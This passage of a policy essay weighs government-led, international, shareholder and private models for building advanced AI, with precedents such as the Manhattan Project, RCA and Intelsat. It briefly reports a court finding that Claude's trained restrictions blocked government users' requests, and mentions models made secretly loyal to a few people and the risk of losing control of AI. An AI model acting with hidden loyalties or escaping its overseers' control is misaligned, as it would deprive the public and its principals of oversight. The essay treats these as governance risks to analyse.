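The export limits on strong encryption are one example of such a conflict. In another, American companies shared technical information with China after failed rocket launches, and in 1999 the United States put commercial satellites back under its arms-export rules. After someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress tightened the rules on who could keep dangerous microbes.

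The commercial phases of the three older technologies lasted about 9, 21 and 10 years. The American government imposed its main restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, almost ten years after AI's commercial phase began. This timing is consistent with the earlier phases, though three cases are too few to establish a normal length.

Most of Leung's predictions about AI have held up. She expected laws to constrain AI firms more. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). She also expected firms to face more pressure to serve national defence, with some resisting and others selling willingly. Finally, she expected more use of tools such as export controls. The chip restrictions and the Pentagon's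 dispute with Anthropic fit these predictions well.

Leung's prediction that researchers would lose political influence was bolder, because in 2018 protests by Google's staff had just led the company to give up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, but the judges ruled for the Pentagon. Leung was probably right about this too, although a legal brief is a poor test of political influence.

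Some of these predictions were fairly safe, since important new technologies nearly always attract more laws. The model does not predict whether a state will lead development. Private firms kept making satellites, medicines and encryption software after the state tightened its control, which suggests that a state can greatly increase its control without taking over development. But the US government largely led the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, in the middle of biotechnology's commercial phase.

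### The Genesis Mission

The largest American government programme for AI research, the Genesis Mission, began after the workshop. The White House announced it in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of science within ten years, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that several other agencies are contributing.

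The Genesis Mission supported 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories, which both grew out of the Manhattan Project, lead 13 of them. These 13 projects cover fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (2026).

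The Genesis Mission comes closer to the strict definition than anything else the US government has done, because the government decides whether it continues. But its projects mainly apply AI to particular scientific problems rather than try to build the first system that speeds up AI research tenfold. The whole $5 billion is also only a tenth of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026. Darío Gil, the official in charge, had to answer reports that his office was taking money from other research to pay for even this sum. A project large enough to overtake the companies would need a new decision by Congress.

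### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a $200 million contract the company signed in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to give way, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

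In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that one of the two designations of the company as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

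The second case depended on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude a supplier if someone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" its product to disrupt how it works. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation. The judges concluded that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt that the model would work when needed. They rejected the retaliation claim because, in their view, the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not the company's support for regulating AI.

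Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law with hostile states in mind, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to do so because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

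None of this made Anthropic's work government-led. The Pentagon did not decide whether the company could train a model, and it was removing Anthropic's system, not acquiring it. By September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers. In 1942, the Army could accept DuPont's conditions because they concerned profit and patents and did not restrict how the Army could use the plutonium. The dispute therefore makes a contract with Anthropic less likely, but it may make one with a less demanding company easier.

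Two actions in June 2026 gave the government more direct control. Constantin reports that a presidential memo barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying, without permission, a model that the armed forces depend on. That month the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access overnight. So officials can already stop a company from offering a finished model, but the strict definition of a government-led project also requires them to control development and acquire the result.

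### Shares in AI companies and bills in Congress

President Trump confirmed in June 2026 that officials were discussing whether the government should own part of the leading AI companies. Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that would pay dividends to American households (Deutscher 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Sam Altman suggested a stake of 5 percent in each leading company, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed 50 percent.

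A 5 percent shareholder can collect dividends but cannot stop a training run. Even Sanders's 50 percent stake would fall just short of the majority that the workshop required for a government laboratory, unless officials also ran the company or filled most of its board. But the discussion has changed considerably since 2025, when three workshop participants thought the political climate ruled out nationalisation. By October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman was calling for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

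Congress has mostly considered regulation. In December 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None of the proposals had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast their models improve.

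Even under these laws, the companies would choose what to start and would keep the finished systems, so their projects would not be government-led.

### China's approach

China's government has not taken over its leading AI developers either, but its support and supervision have grown. In January 2025 state-backed investors set up a national fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, for the AI industry. That August, the AI Plus plan set targets for spreading AI through industry, public services and government. In November 2026 the planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

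This resembles Leung's description of the United States, where the state relies on firms while increasing its control over them. But outsiders might not notice if Chinese officials informally took over a company's main decisions. The workshop's 34 percent does not cover a Chinese project, because its question assumed that the system first appears in the United States.

### The Navy and RCA

The participants' favourite route, a consortium, has a partial precedent in the creation of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in 1919. The US Navy had taken control of most American radio stations during the First World War. Its secretary, Josephus Daniels, wanted to make the monopoly permanent, but Congress would not agree. When General Electric was about to sell its powerful long-distance transmitters to the British-controlled Marconi companies, two naval officers, William Bullard and Stanford Hooper,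 urged it to keep the technology in American hands.

General Electric stopped the sale and founded RCA, which took over the American Marconi company. Over the next two years, agreements with AT&T, Westinghouse and others combined the companies' patents. No single company could have made good radios using only its own. The companies owned and ran the business, but RCA's rules limited foreigners to a fifth of its shares, and Bullard attended board meetings for the government.

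RCA would not meet the strict definition, because the Navy did not direct its research or acquire the result. The Navy got most of what it wanted without spending public money on a takeover. One workshop participant similarly thought that an AI consortium might need only coordination from the government. But the American radio companies had a strong commercial reason to combine, since each held patents that the others needed. AI companies can each build a complete system, so officials would have to offer them another incentive or threaten them. Consolidation also led the Justice Department to bring an antitrust suit in 1930, and in 1932 General Electric and Westinghouse had to give up their shares in RCA.

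### Shorter timelines and stronger security concerns

If advanced AI is close, a government-led project is less likely, because governments take time to set one up and get results. ARPA, a small agency that needed little permission, took about 17 months from inviting bids to connecting four computers in a network. The Army took almost three years to produce a bomb after Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so they would not apply before the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it immediately. Officials might also fail to notice when advanced AI arrives, since a system that speeds up research is less alarming than one that can design a weapon.

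A short timeline also limits the possible routes. A government laboratory would need years to recruit staff and catch up, so the government would have to use the companies' employees, through a contract or a consortium. Nationalisation or legal compulsion could be quick in theory, but employees could leave.

Stronger security concerns make a government-led project more likely, though they need not lead to a takeover. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had reached that goal and asked for government support. Participants who thought the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which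 would have required officials to bypass normal procedures. Those more worried about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Many of the suggestions, such as investment, looser energy rules and access to classified data, would have helped private developers.

A made-up example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the chance of a government-led project is 10 percent if the system arrives by the end of 2028 and 45 percent if it arrives later. With a 30 percent chance of early arrival, the overall figure is about 34 percent, the same as the workshop's. Raising the chance of early arrival to 70 percent lowers the overall figure to about 20 percent. If security fears then raised the chance of a government-led project to 20 percent for early arrival and 60 percent for later arrival, the overall figure would rise back to 32 percent.

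The evidence for shorter timelines is stronger so far than the evidence that security fears will produce a government-led project. Since 2025 the government has become much more willing to intervene, excluding a supplier, suspending models and discussing shares, but it has not started a project to build advanced AI. A forecast nearer 20 percent than 34 therefore seems reasonable at the end of 2026, although a serious AI disaster or a Chinese crash programme could raise it quickly. The chance is higher under the looser definition, which only requires the government to make half of the important decisions. Officials could come close to that by approving releases and limiting how fast models improve, while the companies kept building and owning the systems.

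## Which kind of organisation should build advanced AI

Even if a government is unlikely to build advanced AI, that is not an argument against a government project. The history of the atomic bomb is not an argument for one either, because the US Army's success in running that programme in wartime does not prove that a state would do as well with a technology in which companies already lead.

Aschenbrenner does not separate the two questions. In Situational Awareness he calls his main claim "descriptive", because he thinks some kind of government project is coming whether people like it or not. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson disagree in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI. They accept that rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but argue that more than one could remain. If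 AI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the sales and both cover their costs. A government worried about national security can also sign contracts with several developers instead of merging them.

### A US government project

Aschenbrenner takes the Manhattan Project as his model but gives companies a larger role. He suggests that AI developers, cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, with a relationship like the one between Boeing and the Pentagon. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the companies would sell civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed. Congress knew almost nothing about the bomb, so he wants legislators involved this time and suggests that the Senate confirm the senior officials.

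The proposal assumes that AI will soon be the most powerful weapon in the world. In that case, Aschenbrenner argues, private companies could not protect it from Chinese spies, and no chief executive should command it, whereas governments have courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders. AI companies' special governance arrangements, he writes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He probably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government would manage the safety problems well, but he trusts competing start-ups even less.

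His own reasoning gives grounds to doubt the checks he relies on. He warns that the head of an AI company could overthrow the government without help from employees, because AI would be doing most of their work by then. A president in charge of the same system might need soldiers and officials just as little, and could bypass any general who might refuse an order.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) raise a different objection, that a secret military project would make the public lose trust in AI, as the association with weapons did with nuclear power. Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They also think such a project could start a race that China might win, because China is expanding its electricity supply much faster. They prefer the Apollo programme as a model because it was public and civilian.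 But their plan is mostly about education, energy, data and safety research, and it leaves open who would train the most capable models.

### An international project

Some people would prefer several governments to share control, and often suggest the physics laboratory CERN as a model. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that spying is not a serious problem in basic physics but would be for an AI laboratory with staff from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection.

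Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) offers another precedent in Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. In 1960 AT&T was planning its own system, which would have served mainly rich countries. The US government wanted to reach poorer countries too, to win them over from the Soviet Union. In August 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to work with other nations. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first was launched in 1965, and the network reached every continent by 1969.

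The voting rules gave the United States control of most decisions, but not all. Its share of the votes started at 60.1 percent and could never fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percent from other countries. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so the Americans needed some European support. On budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block a decision indefinitely. In return for its early dominance, the United States promised to renegotiate, and from 1973 its share could not exceed 40 percent.

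William MacAskill adapts these rules to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founding members would be the United States, four allies it shares intelligence with, and four countries important for making chips. They would ban the most advanced training runs outside the project and pay one or more companies to develop AI. Half the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut them down.

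The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and could win an ordinary vote alone. A major decision, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founding members. The other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67 percent, just over the two-thirds needed.

An international project to build advanced AI may take too long to set up. Intelsat's interim agreement took two years to reach, although the United States was in a hurry, had a large technical lead and was negotiating with few partners. Some forecasters now expect AI to be able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027. Intelsat also gave its members free access to its technical information, which was acceptable partly because armed forces had separate secret satellites. Governments could not separate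 the military uses of advanced AI so easily. MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives but worries about bureaucracy and abuse of power. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) notes that the group does not currently plan to continue most of this work.

### Companies with shareholders around the world

Bostrom thinks ordinary company law could do much to spread ownership of advanced AI across countries without a treaty. In his model, one or more companies develop advanced AI, and people, pension funds and governments anywhere can buy shares. He suggests limiting any one country's holding to perhaps 20 percent. The host government regulates the companies and can block a dangerous product, but promises not to seize them. He compares this to the American defence industry, where the main firms are privately owned but the government controls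 them closely. Powerful people in many countries would have a financial reason to protect the companies, and China could invest in them as well as compete with them.

Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than nationalisation. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 percent of the world's population, shared an AI project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's company shares. The gap is small, and it depends on assuming that a nationalised project would give foreigners nothing. Most people in poor countries would have almost no say under either arrangement.

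Bostrom's model is the closest to what exists now, and became closer when Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Its weak point is the government's promise, which officials would be most tempted to break when AI became most valuable. Bostrom suggests putting some data centres abroad and giving foreign governments keys that they could use together to shut down the American ones. But the US government made Anthropic suspend two AI models in June 2026, and it seems unlikely to accept foreign control over American computers.

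### Private companies under general rules

Adam Thierer argues that the government should keep more distance in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He wants AI to develop as the commercial internet did, with companies free to try new products without asking permission. He warns against repeating the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set American airlines' routes and fares. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter chose to deal with the board's problems, decided that it protected the airlines so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers. Thierer expects government-owned AI to be slower and more prone to favouritism, and fears that officials would influence what content models may produce. He would deal with harms through broad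 taxes and laws that apply to every industry.

The internet supports only half of this argument. Private companies did most to spread the internet, but ARPA paid for and controlled the first large network. One of Thierer's examples of political pressure also fits his argument poorly. The head of the Federal Communications Commission threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage, although the government did not own the broadcasters. People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, uses a similar case involving CBS to argue that private ownership gives companies little protection from a president. Thierer could fairly answer that general laws would give officials less discretion than licences do. But those laws mostly punish harm after it happens, which is little use if the harm could be catastrophic. Meanwhile, competition gives each company a reason to release a model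 before testing is finished.

### Public ownership

Ackerman wants to end private ownership of the AI companies because he considers AI a weapon of mass destruction. He argues that outsiders cannot tell whether employees' warnings about extinction are sincere or meant to impress investors. He also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports, which by his account would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage.

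Senator Bernie Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public should share the companies' profits because they trained their models on humanity's books, art and conversations. His bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, and give the government equal representation on their boards. He cites the funds through which Norway and Alaska share out their oil wealth. These are good precedents for paying dividends but not for government control of companies, since neither fund decides where companies drill. The proposal has divided Republicans. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, opposed government stakes, while Trump hinted that he liked the idea.

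In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that the US government fully take over the two companies, but only if investors give up on them. The research teams would become national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. Judging by Anthropic's share sale, investors have not given up yet.

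If a government bought an AI company, the employees would move to civil service pay. Many would probably leave, since AI researchers have better-paid alternatives. Whittle and his engineers left Power Jets after the British government bought it.

Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) objects from the left that public ownership does not guarantee democratic control. The Manhattan Project, for example, was publicly owned, but most Americans did not know it existed.

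### Five effects of the choice

The entries in this table are rough judgements, and the details of each plan could change them.

| Proposal | Security against theft | Racing | Safety effort | Concentration of power | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government project | Strong protection, but a bigger target | Ends among American companies, may grow with China | Depends on a few officials | Very high | Pooled chips help, reorganisation hurts |
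| International project | Many countries to secure | Falls among allies | More governments can object | High, but shared | Slow to start |
| Bostrom's model | Depends on state help | Foreign investors have less reason to race | Depends on regulation | Split between company and state | Little delay |
| Private companies, general rules | Weakest without state help | Continues | Depends on customers and courts | Spread out, unless one company pulls far ahead | Little delay |
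| Public ownership | Depends on who manages it | Falls only if companies merge | Could put safety before profit | High, unless outsiders have real control | Risk of losing staff |

Hadshar and Davidson compare several competing Western projects with a single one. They expect the single project to have fewer computer systems to guard and better government protection, but also to attract earlier and more determined attacks. Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union from inside Los Alamos, while private contractors such as DuPont kept the Army's secrets. Both cases weaken the argument that developers must merge to be secure.

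A merger would end the race among American companies. By pooling chips, it might also increase the American lead over China, leaving more time to slow down at a dangerous point. But China might pool its own chips in response, or blockade Taiwan, whose factories make the most advanced ones. Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that a project created to beat China would find it politically easy to pause. The Manhattan Project is some evidence for this, since work continued without a break after Germany surrendered. But the United States was still at war with Japan, so this is weak evidence about what a government would do in peacetime.

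There is less historical evidence about safety. Competition can push companies to skimp on safety, but it also gives them a reason to look for faults in one another's products. At Hanford, the private contractor was more cautious than some of the government's physicists. A government that built advanced AI would be judging the safety of its own system, which is much the same conflict of interest the Atomic Energy Commission had, so it would need a separate body to inspect the work.

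Hadshar and Davidson are most worried about concentrated power. If a single project built advanced AI, no competitor would have the skill to expose its misconduct, and it would face less commercial pressure to sell its best models to outsiders. A few people could also more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to them. If one company gets too far ahead, one remedy they propose is to make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used to train its best model.

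The opening of Bell's patents in 1956 is a useful precedent for this remedy, even where it failed. It failed in telephone equipment, where AT&T still controlled the market, and AI companies that bought a rival's weights would similarly still need enough chips to use them. Selling weights would also create more copies for spies to steal, which wasn't a risk with Bell's patents because they were already public.

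The best government projects were impressively fast, but the Army and ARPA were not taking over work that companies were already doing well. Such a handover can cause delay, as it did when the British government gave Whittle's engine to Rover.

None of the past cases, including the atomic bomb, involved controlling a system that could do research itself. An AI system that could improve its successors might turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one, and its owners might have only days to decide whether to trust results they did not fully understand. Bostrom thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow, and that much would depend on the judgement of whoever was in charge. He suggests placing government representatives inside the companies. Every proposal in this section would need a similar arrangement.

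### Why Hadshar and Davidson lean against a single project

Hadshar and Davidson think merging the Western projects would "probably" do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They stress that they are very unsure, and that nobody should be confident that a merger would be good. They would change their minds if security were possible only with a single project, if regulation could not restrain competing companies, or if someone designed convincing limits on a single project's power.

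Their view also depends on their estimate that the risk of people losing control of AI is below 10 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that a merger would cut that risk by a fifth but double the risk of a dictatorship from 2 to 4 percent. If the risk of losing control is 5 percent, the merger cuts it to 4, but the two risks together rise from 7 to 8 percent. If it is 40 percent, the merger cuts it to 32, and the total falls from 42 to 36 percent. So two people who agree about a merger's effects could still disagree about whether to have one if they estimate the risk of losing control differently.

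Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a well-run and a badly run project matters more than the number of projects. That seems right, and it favours starting with strict security and inspections at several companies. The government could merge them later if those measures failed, but breaking up a single project that had become very powerful would be much harder.

### Ding's argument about adoption

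Most arguments for a crash programme assume that the first country to build advanced AI will gain a great advantage. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues instead from the historical record that countries become leading economic powers by spreading general-purpose technologies through the whole economy. He discusses this in *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an interview about his book on the podcast The New Bazaar.

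France produced many of the major breakthroughs of the First Industrial Revolution, but Britain had more people who understood practical mechanics. In the late nineteenth century the United States sent its best chemistry students to Germany for doctorates, yet it overtook its rivals because it trained more mechanical engineers. Japan led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but it was slower to use computers across its other industries and never passed the United States. Adoption is slow because people have to reorganise their work. Factories gained little from electricity when they only replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor. The gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and changed the layout of the building.

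Ding therefore wants governments to train many ordinary engineers and keep trade open. He expects adoption to take decades even if AI speeds up its own development, because people will still have to supervise the systems and reorganise businesses around them. Chessen and Martell use his argument to support their Apollo-style programme. If Ding is right, being a few months ahead of China matters less, and developers can spend more time on testing.

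The argument is about economic power over decades and is weaker for weapons. The United States gained a large military advantage from the atomic bomb in 1945 without spreading nuclear technology through its economy. The argument also doesn't address the risks that arise during development. Someone could steal a dangerous model, or its developers could lose control of it, before any business had adopted it. Training more engineers would not settle who guards the laboratory or who can stop a training run.
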